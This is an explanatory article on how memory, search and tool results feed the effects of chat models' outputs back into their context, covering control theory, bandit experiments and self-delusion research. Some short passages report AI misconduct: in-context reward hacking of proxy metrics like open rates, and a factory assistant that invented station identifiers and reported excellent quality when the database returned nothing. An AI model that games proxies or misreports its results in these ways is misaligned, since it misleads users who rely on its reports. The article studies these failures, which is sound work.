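# How memory, search and tool results let chat models observe the effects of their outputs

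## What a chat model can see of the effects of its outputs

A chat model is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) that its developer has trained further to answer people's messages. People use the finished model for months, and its outputs have effects. A user sends the email it drafted, runs the code it wrote, or acts on its advice about a lease. Memory features, search and tools can give the model some information about these effects. Comparison with a chat model that has none of them shows most clearly what they add.

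Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how likely each possible output is for a given input. Between training runs the weights are fixed, so conversations don't change them. New information can then reach the model only through its context window, the text it can read when it produces its next output. Separate software called the harness fills that window. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes the harness as code that wraps around the model and controls every call to it. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, runs outside tools and keeps track of state.

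At each turn of a plain chat, the harness does little more than give the model the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far (including the model's own earlier replies) and the user's newest message. The model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token joins the context before the model computes the next. Then nothing runs until the user writes again. A new conversation starts from the instructions alone. Many consumer assistants now carry some memory between conversations, but a bare chat model has none.

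The user's next message already gives the model feedback. If the model gives a recipe for eight and the user replies that only two people are eating, its next recipe can serve two, although its weights haven't changed (researchers call this in-context learning). But users report only what they have noticed and are willing to type, usually within minutes, and most effects of an answer come later than that. A user who leaves without replying gives the model no feedback, whether the answer was perfect or useless. The model loses any feedback it did receive when the conversation ends.

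### Open and closed loops

Åström and Murray's control engineering textbook defines feedback as a connection between two or more dynamical systems that influence each other. The loop is closed when the systems form a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. Worley (2024) applies this distinction to AI in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, arguing that an open-loop system can carry out a plan but cannot change it in response to results, because its inputs do not depend on its outputs.

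The cycle has four steps for a chat model. Here c is the context, y is the output and w is the state of the world outside the model.

- y ~ p(y | c). The model draws an output, with probabilities that depend on the context.
- w′ = f(w, y, u). The world changes, partly because of y and partly because of everything else that happens, u.
- o = g(w′). A person or a program takes an observation of the changed world.
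- c′ = (c, y, o). The harness builds a later context, which includes the observation.

In an open loop, the model never receives o. It may still read new text later, but that text would have been the same whatever the model had written.

The loop is closed if a different output y, with c, w and u unchanged, would have led, through the world, to a different later context. A date stamp that the harness inserts every morning fails this test because the date does not depend on the model's output. A user's complaint passes because the user read y and would have typed something else after a better answer.

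A weather forecast that the model requests is a harder case. The later context depends on y, because a different request would have returned a different forecast. But the request only selected which part of the world the model would read about, and did not change the weather. The forecast therefore gives the model information about the world, but not about an effect of y. Much of what search returns is like this, which is why the test includes the words "through the world".

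In the discussion under his essay, Worley grants that control theory treats open and closed as binary, but adds that some systems are more closed than others because they get more information back and use it more extensively. He counts language models without memory as open-loop "in a sense". He also notes that a system can look open at one level and be closed at another, giving the example of a language model whose weights never change but whose memory or context changes its behaviour.

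### Why rereading the transcript is not enough

A chat model rereads its own outputs, since every token it produces enters the context and every earlier reply is there at the next turn. In *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) raised this as an objection to Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, asking why the loop between action and perception isn't closed when the model produces a token and then perceives it. Kulveit answered that it sort of is while the model is running, but that the result is like a short-term memory that isn't stored.

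The test above gives a stricter answer. If the model had written something else, the transcript would be different, but only because the output is copied into the context, without affecting anything in the world. The transcript therefore records y but contains no o. Reynolds, commenting on Worley's essay, makes a similar point. He says that outputs returning to the context window make a system autoregressive (its next output depends on its previous ones), but he does not think this is enough for a closed loop. Reynolds asks for more than the test does. He wants an evaluation of the output against some objective to come back, while the textbook definition requires only that the cycle be complete. The looser definition is more useful here because much feedback arrives as a bare fact, and somebody still has to work out whether it is good or bad.

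*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why a model should learn nothing about the world from its own words. Its example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and θ is the number of the box that holds it. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. Someone trains a model on records of the expert's choices, then asks it to choose without telling it θ.

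The model has no evidence favoring either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Suppose it then treats its own choice like the expert's choices in the records, which always matched the prize. Then P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, where a is the box chosen, and the model predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model should instead treat its choice as an intervention, written do(a), which breaks the link from the hidden fact to the choice. Then P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2, the same probability as before the choice.

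Once the box is open, the probability of θ in their formula, given the choice a and the observed content o, is proportional to P(θ) · P(o | θ, a). Suppose box 1 holds the frog. The product is 1/2 · 0 for θ = 1 and 1/2 · 1 for θ = 2, so the prize is certainly in box 2. All of this information came from o, and Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

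Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that has this fault. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer corrects it to tacos, and the assistant agrees, but at the next question it goes back to cheeseburgers. The context holds two statements about the menu, and the assistant treats the one it made up as evidence. Ortega and colleagues note that this delusion depends on a hidden fact that the expert knew and the model does not, and that it does less harm where the observations are rich enough to reveal that fact. A model that rereads its own working may still catch an arithmetic slip, because the correct sum follows from what is already in the context, but it can't work out from that context whether anyone opened the email.

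### A newsletter, and six links

In an invented example, a shop owner asks a chat model for a subject line for the shop's monthly newsletter, pastes the suggestion into a mailing service and sends the newsletter to customers. Only 4% of recipients open the email, compared with 9% the month before. The model's output has clearly had some effect, and the effect looks poor. Several separate things have to happen for the model to do better next month. The list below divides them into six links; it is this reference's own checklist, not a standard one from the literature.

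| Link | What it requires | The newsletter in plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The output changes something outside the model | Present: recipients see the line, and most leave the email unopened |
| Trace | Something records the change | Present: the mailing service counts opens |
| Delivery | The record reaches a later context | Missing: the count stays in the owner's account |
| Attribution | Something connects the result with the output that caused it | Missing: no context holds both the subject line and the 4% |
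| Adjustment | A later output differs because of the result | Missing: the model has nothing to adjust to |
| Retention | The adjustment lasts beyond the conversation | Missing: the next conversation starts from the instructions |

The process fails at delivery, so every later step fails too. The newsletter is still a favourable case, because the mailing service keeps a count. Much of what chat models produce leaves no record of its effects that anyone could deliver. If a tenant follows a model's advice on a lease and overpays for three years, there may be no record linking the overpayment to a conversation, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

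The owner can report the result to the model herself. Suppose she returns to the same conversation a month later and types that the newsletter got 4%, down from 9%. The transcript alone gave the model no feedback, but it contains the exact subject line that got 4%, so the model can now connect the result to its output. If she instead opens a new conversation and mentions only the figure, the model sees the result without the output that led to it, so she has to paste in the subject line as well. In either case, the model's conclusions don't carry over to the next conversation unless she includes them.

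Having both facts on one page is not enough to attribute the fall to the subject line. On a list of 10,000 addresses, a fall from 900 opens to 400 is far too large for chance, but it could have other causes. The email may have gone out in a holiday week, a spam filter may have caught it, or the shop may have added two thousand addresses of people who never asked for it. All of these belong to u in the notation above. The 9% comes from another month with another u, so the comparison doesn't show how this month's email would have done with a different subject line. Sending two subject lines to random halves of the list would come much closer to showing that, because both halves would share the same month.

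A model that knows nothing about the shop could take 4% for a success. Compared with last month's 9%, it becomes an error signal, a measure of how far the result is from what the owner wants. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding text of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) reserve the word feedback for this narrower sense, in which the margin of error relative to a goal controls the behaviour. They also warn that too strong a correction can make the error grow. A machine that follows a moving light and overshoots gets an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and swings wider each time until it misses. A model that responded to one bad month by throwing out everything about the old subject lines might overcorrect in the same way, but more slowly.

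The shop as a whole can still learn. The owner sees the 4%, decides that the chat model is no good at subject lines and writes the next one herself. Worley points out that open-loop AI systems are still parts of closed-loop systems that include a human. Here the feedback reaches the owner but not the model, so any improvement is in what the owner does.

### Acting without perceiving

The argument that this gap is the main thing missing from language models goes back to 2023, when *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar) and then *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov) compared language models with the brain as described by active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, a brain constantly predicts its own sensory inputs and reduces any mismatch between prediction and input by revising its model of the world or by acting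 on the world until the inputs match. A person who expects to be holding a cup of tea, but isn't, can drop the expectation or reach for the cup.

A language model in training receives text and revises its predictions of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the model's outputs also change the world, and that some of these changes show up in the text that later models read. They therefore disagree with the many commentators who had concluded that such a model is a passive predictor. People publish the model's text on web pages, carry out plans they asked it for, and pick up concepts and phrasings from it. Other software takes its output as input. In 2023, however, developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly did not feed into the new one's training. Kulveit and Hadshar use a term from control theory for this, saying that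 the action loop is open.

Both texts list ways the loop might close. Kulveit and colleagues count learning within the context and live web search as minimal versions, and they rank three slower but deeper routes through retraining by how tight a loop each would make. In the loosest, a model's published outputs end up in the next model's training data. In a tighter one, the developer fine-tunes later versions on users' conversations, and in the tightest, the model updates continuously on users' replies. A loop is tighter when the delay is shorter, more of the old weights are kept between versions, and a larger share of the training data comes from the model's own interactions. They focus on retraining because only retraining changes the model that the next user meets, while a model with fixed weights has only the minimal versions.

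They also predict two effects of closing the loop. The first is greater self-awareness, meaning that the model gets better at working out what it is and where it stands in the world. They compare this to a person whose only sensory input is the feed from dozens of security cameras, and who has to find out which figure on the screens is herself. Knowing her hair colour would help, but waving a hand would settle it much faster. The second is that models will pull the world towards their own predictions, since a model can reduce its error by changing the world as well as by predicting better.

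Kulveit and Hadshar state their confidence in each part of their argument. They call it "borderline obvious" that language models act on the world, are moderately confident about the open loop and the ways of closing it, and mark the predicted consequences as speculative. *Predictive Minds* makes a slightly stronger claim, that increased self-awareness is a straightforward prediction of the theory, but this depends on how well the theory fits language models, and neither text reports an experiment. When Filan interviewed Kulveit, he objected to the camera example on the grounds that a person could also locate herself without moving, by looking for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that such methods exist but said they are probably slower and less reliable, so action may speed up self-knowledge without being necessary for it.

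The claim about the open loop still describes the newsletter in plain chat, but it no longer describes every deployed model. What a model reads of its effects now depends on its harness, and many harnesses return far more than the user's next message. Kulveit and Hadshar in a way allowed for this when they wrote that the loop being closed is not an intrinsic property of the AI but something that happens in the world outside it. Two copies of the same weights can therefore differ in whether their loop is open or closed.

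### Goals, agency and the loop

Kulveit and Hadshar note that none of this requires the model to want anything. Suppose a computation inside a model produces an unusually good explanation of a formula. Students learn the explanation from the chat, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers and blogs. If that model has or finds the same computation, training reinforces the computation because it now predicts the text well. They recommend thinking of this feedback loop as a dynamical system.

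That claim is about whether a loop needs an agent. Many writers also hold that an agent needs a loop, which is compatible with it. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. By this standard the model that wrote the subject line was not an agent, because it acted but observed nothing. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction using a thermostat, which has a very simple model of the world (switch on, room warms up), a temperature sensor and a switch. A language model on its own has only the world model, and a human usually works the sensor and the switch for it. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require a longer loop, in which an agent's history, repertoire and environment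 shape its actions and goals, which in turn change all three. A model that loses its history after each conversation has trouble meeting this requirement.

The view that purpose requires feedback often starts from Rosenblueth and colleagues, who write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. They also classify some purposeful behaviour as working without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. The two statements are consistent if signals from the goal are needed at some time, as they were before the strike, but not necessarily during the act. A single chat reply resembles the strike because the prompt guides it and nothing corrects it once it has been sent. So one can call a single reply purposeful on this older account and still deny that the model is an agent over the months in which it writes newsletters.

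Others think a closed loop would not be enough to make a model an agent. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) measures language models against embodied and enactive theories of mind, on which an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself as an individual and be the source of its own actions. It finds that they fall well short, though it grants that autoregression gives them a powerful form of recursion and that the software that extends them into "agents" moves them some way towards being a source of action. On this view, the model could receive the 4% figure and improve every month without becoming an agent.

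Kulveit told Filan that the more the loop closes, and the more bits of information flow through it, the more the system becomes something one would describe as an agent. A harness that runs a program after every edit and returns the full error report supplies thousands of bits within a minute, compared with the very few from an owner who types one open rate into a chat window once a month.

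## How a model with fixed weights can adjust to feedback

If the mailing service sends its open counts to the harness, the harness can put last month's count into the context beside the subject line used that month. The probability of each token depends on everything in the context, so the count can change the next subject line the model writes. Memory, search and tools all affect a chat model by adding to its context.

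The model may infer from the result that, for instance, readers ignored a line full of exclamation marks, and write a plainer one. Or it may just continue the pattern of the earlier lines. If the record holds mostly good attempts, either process improves the next output, so an improvement alone doesn't show that the model used the result.

### Choosing between two subject lines

Say the shop owner now has two candidate lines. She sends line A to 100 randomly chosen customers and line B to 40 others on the same day. Twelve people open A and five open B. (Opens are only a stand-in for what the shop wants, and a model can raise such a number at the expense of the real aim, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. The calculation takes opens at face value.)

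A uniform prior treats every open rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any data arrive. With this prior, the estimated rate after k opens from n emails is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 12 of 100 | 5 of 40 |
| Raw rate | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Estimate with a uniform prior | 13/102 = 12.7% | 6/42 = 14.3% |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 3.3 points | 5.3 points |
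| Chance that the true rate is above 20% | 2% | 14% |

B is barely ahead, with about a 58% chance that its true rate is higher than A's. Most of its lead comes from the prior, which acts like adding one opened and one unopened email to each sample, and so pulls the smaller sample further towards 50%. If the owner instead starts from last month's 9% and gives it the weight of 100 emails, the estimates become 21/200 = 10.5% for A and 14/140 = 10.0% for B, and A leads.

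A greedy learner always sends the current leader. With the second prior, it would drop B after 40 emails and never collect the data that could reverse that choice. A good learner tests B under either prior, because B's rate is less certain and a mistake about it could lose many opens. If B's true rate is only 8%, another 100 emails with it lose about five opens compared with A. If the true rate is 20%, switching to B gains over 700 opens every month on a list of 10,000. The test is worthwhile as long as many newsletters remain, but for the last one the owner should pick the leader.

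Two standard algorithms handle this trade-off between exploring (trying uncertain options) and exploiting (using the best one so far). Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each estimate, and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. Thompson sampling draws one plausible rate for each line and sends the line with the higher draw. With the uniform prior, it would send B 58% of the time.

### The bandit experiments of 2024

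Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on text versions of such problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and the model read its earlier choices and payouts before each new choice. They ran GPT-4 with their plainest prompt 20 times, for 500 choices each. In over 60% of these runs, it stopped pressing the best button at some point and never returned to it. In some other set-ups, the model failed because it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

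Only one set-up explored well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a history that outside code had condensed to the number of presses and average payout for each button. It earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but failed without the condensed history. The table above is condensed in the same way, whereas a raw log would have been 140 lines of "opened" and "not opened". Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the model either made arithmetic errors when it summarised the raw log or did not summarise it.

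Later that year, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) reported much larger gains on a different kind of task in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. The model read a bank customer's message, guessed which of 77 categories it belonged to, and was told only whether the guess was right. Over 10,000 messages, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. The gains nearly vanished when the experimenters removed or inverted the feedback. Models also learned without familiar category names. On a 150-category task with meaningless labels, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, but it did not improve without feedback.

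However, the models did not learn effectively when the context held every past guess with its verdict. The best results came when the harness discarded the wrong guesses. In the 72.2% run, it also showed only a random tenth of the right ones each time, which made the model's guesses more varied. Much of the verdicts' effect therefore came from the harness using them to choose which guesses the model would see and imitate. The model still had to find the right answers by guessing, since nobody gave it worked examples, but the experiment is only weak evidence that a model can learn from reading about its own mistakes.

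### Using the scores or copying the attempts

Researchers call this set-up in-context reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In the in-context version, the weights stay fixed while the record of attempts and rewards grows.

The strongest evidence that models use the rewards comes from Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*. Their harness shows the model all its earlier attempts with numerical scores, and alternately prompts the model for something new and for the best answer yet. They tested GPT-4.1 on 100 puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers. It solved 90% of them within 50 tries, compared with 49% when the tries were independent. GPT-4.1 produced the scores in this test itself, so it got no information from the outside world. But GPT-4.1 mini also beat the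 rival methods by about 20% in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that supplies its own scores.

Song and colleagues also asked the model to write abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and scored each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while other methods levelled off. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so it must have got some information from the scores, although longer text can also raise this kind of score.

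*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn from rewards in context by changing those rewards. Qwen-3.5-9B tried each programming problem up to 50 times. It could see its earlier attempts and the share of tests each had passed, and it did better than with an empty context. When the scores were reversed, so that the worst programs had the highest scores, the model did only slightly worse than with true scores. Random scores, or no scores at all, gave almost the same improvement as true ones.

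They then measured how often the model copied earlier programs. When it saw no previous attempts, 16.3% of its new programs matched one of ten stored ones. When it could read those ten without their scores, the share rose to 34.3%. The share matching the worst of the ten rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and showing that program's true low score only reduced this to 2.5%. Telling the model not to imitate repeated failures hardly reduced copying. Position mattered far more than the score. Moving the best program to the end of the record raised the share of new programs that matched it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

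Kwon and colleagues conclude that models mostly imitate what the context shows them and use the reward only a little. One of their supporting figures is weaker than it looks. Across six models, stored attempts helped in 147 combinations of model and problem, and true scores beat both random and flipped scores in only 14 of these. If the scores made no difference and no results tied, true scores would come out on top by chance in at least a third of the cases. Ties must therefore have been common, and a tie counts against the reward under the definition used, a problem that doesn't affect the copying measurements.

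The results conflict with Monea and colleagues' finding that inverted verdicts ruin learning. A difference between the tasks may explain this. The banking model received a new message every time, so a wrong label in the context could mislead it directly. Kwon and colleagues' model retried the same problem, where even a failed program may contain usable code. The conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that scores did matter, is harder to resolve. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, none above 100 billion parameters, so the score may affect larger models more.

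The copying result suggests that showing the model a long list of failed subject lines for the newsletter could do harm, because the model might write more like them even though their open rates were low. Kwon and colleagues found that replacing the stored programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong removed the copying effect. Only about 12% of new programs then matched a stored one, a lower rate than when the model saw no history.

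### Settling too early

Newer models still explore too little when they have to search for themselves. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) let models probe a hidden curve at 48 points to find its highest peak, which was narrow and stood among several low, broad ones. A program of a few lines reached 97% of the maximum on average by spreading 80% of its probes across the whole range and using the rest near the best point found. GPT-5 reached 72%, though the researchers tested it only at its minimal reasoning setting. GPT-5 mini, with more reasoning allowed, reached 58%. When a smaller model failed, it typically found a low peak early and used its remaining probes around it.

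Splitting the probes among several separate runs helped nearly every model tested, although in principle a well-planned single run could do at least as well by making all the same probes. On a task of searching a tree for its most valuable node, GPT-5 scored 0.63 in a single run of 48 queries, while the best of four runs with 12 queries each averaged 0.94. Replacing the raw history with periodic summaries that pointed out unexplored regions also helped, nearly doubling Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve. Both changes remove some of the model's own past from its context, so the improvements fit the finding that models tend to repeat what they read there.

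Models can also settle too early when choosing which agent to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegates 50 tasks, one after another, to either of two agents, one better than the other. In most of the 30 runs, the model settled on one agent within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the tasks. In many of those runs, it chose the worse agent.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

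Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe two failures that arise when a model trained to predict other people's actions starts to act. They call one auto-suggestive delusion. It is the self-delusion of the prize and frog example, where a model took its own random choice of box as a sign of where the prize was. Their version has a stock trader:

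1. An expert knows from a private source whether a stock is about to rise or fall, which are equally likely. He buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit.
2. The training records show his trades and profits but leave out the private source.
3. A model trained on these records learns that each trade has probability 1/2 and that profit follows every trade. For the expert, both predictions are correct.
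4. The model now trades in the expert's place. It can't tell whether the stock will rise, so it picks at random and buys.
5. "Buy" is now in its context. From the expert, this would have been evidence of a coming rise, and the model still predicts a profit with certainty. The true chance is 1/2.

A larger model or more records of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the expert perfectly. The same thing can happen in a chat when a model is unsure who wrote a paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats the guess as fact in later sentences.

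The delusion can also stop a model from exploring. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of a bandit problem with an agent that treated its own past choices as evidence. The agent tended to repeat its choices, and the three runs settled on three different options, at least two of them wrong. When the agent treated its choices as interventions instead, all three runs ended mostly on the same option.

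### Expecting one's own later mistakes

The other failure, predictor-policy incoherence, concerns actions the model hasn't taken yet. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which earns a reward of 1. Any sequence that begins with a heart earns 1 with probability 1/2, and every other sequence earns 0.

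The training records come from players who choose at random. After opening with a diamond, such a player finishes the run only 1/4 of the time, so most winners in the records opened with a heart:

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3.

The predictor can be used as a player by asking it for the moves of a winner. As a result, it opens with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more, as every winner who opened that way did. Playing three diamonds is the better plan, but the predictor usually avoids it because the players in its records tended not to finish it. A chat model might similarly advise against a three-part newsletter series because most of the series it has read about were never finished.

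Douglas and colleagues remedy both failures by retraining the model on its own actions. In the card game, developers have the model play many games, train it on the ones it won, and repeat. The second model never wastes a diamond opening, so its winning games open with diamonds and hearts equally often. The odds of opening with a diamond then double with each round of retraining, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a process converges on an optimal policy in any game with a finite number of steps, states and actions, provided that the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

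The experiments used small models and simple games. A model trained to win at tic-tac-toe averaged 0.71 points a game when it moved first against a random opponent, and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. To study the delusion, they built a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten had a fixed setting that the model could learn, while the last five changed from game to game and only the experts knew them. Retraining cut their measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of padlocks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had become more realistic about its chances but still lacked the experts' knowledge of the last five switches.

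### What observations can supply without retraining

Retraining gives the model evidence about how its own actions turn out and new default expectations that it brings to every later context. Observations in the context can also supply the evidence. If the trader's context lists 20 of its own trades and ten of them made a profit, the formula used for the subject lines gives the correct chance of profit, 11/22 or 1/2.

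In the card game, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to being a player who always finishes a run of diamonds, and 0.9 to playing at random. Opening with a diamond is then worth 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 1/4 = 0.325, less than the 0.5 from a heart. If its context shows one earlier game in which it opened with a diamond and finished the run, the value rises to 0.48. With two such games, the value is 0.73, and a diamond becomes the better opening.

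Observations can also supply the hidden fact itself, which retraining could not give the padlock model. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the delusion then disappears. A trader that can look up the private source no longer needs to infer anything from its own trade.

But these calculations assume a model that can identify which actions in the record were its own and weigh their results properly. The record must include failures, because a list of only profitable trades would reinforce the delusion, yet the experiments on copying suggest that models handle failures badly. On its first trade or first card, the model has no record and can rely only on expectations from training. Most chat models have already had some retraining on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues think such retraining reduces both problems, but they did not test chat models.

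### How long an adjustment lasts

An adjustment lasts only while the text that produced it stays in the context, and that text can drop out even within a single task. When Song and colleagues kept only the three most recent attempts in the context, the results got worse. Monea and colleagues had to drop old guesses once the context window was full. A harness can save the record or store short rules drawn from it (a lesson memory), but then the learning is in the stored text, not in the model.

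Habits from training can weaken the effect of feedback in a model's context. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with fixed rewards, so trying each option once was enough to find the best one. The study changed only the names of the options and measured regret, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. In a clothing recommendation task, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16 when the names were random strings and 0.90 when the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest". With the same change in names, OLMo-3.1-32B's regret rose from 0.47 to 1.00, which means it chose the worst option every time.

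Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly resisted such names: its regret was 0.22, compared with 0.15 for random strings. But its regret rose to 0.56 when the misleading names drew on ordinary knowledge about clothes. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact values are rough. A warning that names might mislead usually helped when they were misleading, and usually did some harm when they were accurate. Subject lines are full of similar associations, so a model trained on a lot of marketing advice may keep choosing the line with "exclusive" in it after a few tolerable results, without getting enough results from a plainer line to show that it does better.

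Developers can train models to explore. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), training rewards a model for its total score over several attempts at a task, which encourages it to gather information in the early attempts and use it later. The model can then adapt from its context in deployment while its weights stay fixed. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained models on bandit problems until they performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even over periods six times longer than those in training. But much of the gain came from better exploitation, and the trained models were more likely than the originals to stop exploring too soon and fail badly early on.

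## Tool results as feedback during a task

A model that can call tools may read the result of an action within seconds and respond to it before the task ends. A tool here is any operation the harness can run for the model, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a test.

### One tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract under which the model never runs anything itself. The developer lists the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. A call then goes through these steps:

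1. The harness sends the model the conversation and the list of tools.
2. The model writes a structured request and stops. The request contains the tool's name, its inputs and an identifier.
3. The harness runs the operation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation again, now with the request and its result at the end. The result has the same identifier as the request.
5. The model continues from there, either with another request or with its final answer.

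The harness sends everything again so that the model can read the result beside the request that led to it.

A tool result can be text, an image or a document. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it can also be empty or carry a flag that marks it as an error. If a tool request lacks a required input, such as the location for a weather forecast, the harness can return a message naming the missing input. Claude will then retry two or three times before apologising to the user.

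Suppose the shop owner has a script that calculates open rates, and she asks the model to leave out emails that bounced. The model uses an editing tool to write this:

```
def open_rate(opened, sent, bounced):
    return opened / (sent - bounce)
```

The model then requests a test that calls the function with 900 opens, 10,200 emails sent and 200 bounced, and checks that it returns 0.09. The harness runs the test and returns `NameError: name 'bounce' is not defined`, with the line number. The model now has the faulty line and the error message in its context. It changes `bounce` to `bounced` and requests the test again, and the test passes.

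Of the six links in the newsletter checklist, only retention is missing here. Attribution, which was hard for the newsletter, is nearly automatic. The identifier ties the result to the request, and almost nothing except the model's edit changed between the two test runs, so the edit must have made the test pass. The error message also narrows the fault to a single word. If the model had written `opened / sent` instead, the test output would have shown only the actual value, 0.088, and the expected value, 0.09, and the model would have had to work out why they differed.

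### What a result is evidence of

The passing test shows that the function handles one set of numbers correctly, but the owner's monthly report could still be wrong. Tool results can be divided into three kinds, according to how much they show about whether an action achieved its purpose.

| Kind of result | Sending a message | Changing the script | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement that the action ran | The mail tool returns "sent" | The editor returns "file saved" | Whether the right change took place |
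| Reading of the changed state | The message is in the sent folder, with the right address and text | The file, read back, contains the new line | Whether the change did any good |
| Evidence that the purpose was achieved | The recipient replies with the information requested | The monthly report shows the right rates | Whether it will last, and what else the action changed |

A test result shows more than the state a model's action produced, but it doesn't fully establish whether the action achieved the user's purpose. The better the test represents what the user wants, the stronger the evidence it provides.

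Acknowledgements are the easiest feedback to get and the weakest evidence of whether an action worked. Even a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the action failed. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, describes a stacking task that the environment scored as a success although the robot software never confirmed the last request, which was to release the object.

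A tool result can mislead the model if it looks in the wrong place. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a user asking a factory assistant built on Qwen3-32B about defects at a bonding station. The model made up a plausible identifier for the station, and the database returned no rows. The model concluded that there were no defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. An action can also have side effects that the tool's response leaves out. The harness in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) therefore stores verified rules about hidden side effects, and removing these rules did more damage than removing any other component.

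Evidence of whether an output serves its purpose is often available only after the model has stopped working. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write checkers, programs that scan source code for a type of security flaw. The model could compile and try out its checker during the task, and a hidden verifier examined the finished version afterwards. Across 21 combinations of model and harness, 78% of the checkers compiled and 74% distinguished the flawed version of the code from the repaired one, but only 32% passed the full evaluation. That evaluation also covered false alarms and proper understanding of the flaw, though part of the drop comes from requirements about the working process, such as finishing normally.

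*Confident and Wrong (2026)* found a similar gap in bug fixing. Each model tried 50 bugs five times. On 33 of them, Llama 4 Maverick submitted a patch every time and never fixed the bug. GPT-5 did the same on 19.

### Self-correction with and without outside results

A model can also look for faults in its answer by rereading it, without calling a tool. Huang, Chen and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way, and that their answers sometimes got worse. *CRITIC* (2023) added tools such as search engines and code interpreters to the procedure. The model answers, a tool provides evidence about the answer, and the model revises it until the check finds no fault. The paper concluded that models could correct themselves with these tools.

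Tool results help because they can show that a model is wrong. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) makes this point using the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of refutation. A model can criticise its own program without refuting anything, whereas running the program tests its behaviour against a standard that doesn't depend on the model. Developers have since gone beyond prompting and trained models to revise code in response to such results. *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) attributes this shift to the poor record of unaided self-correction.

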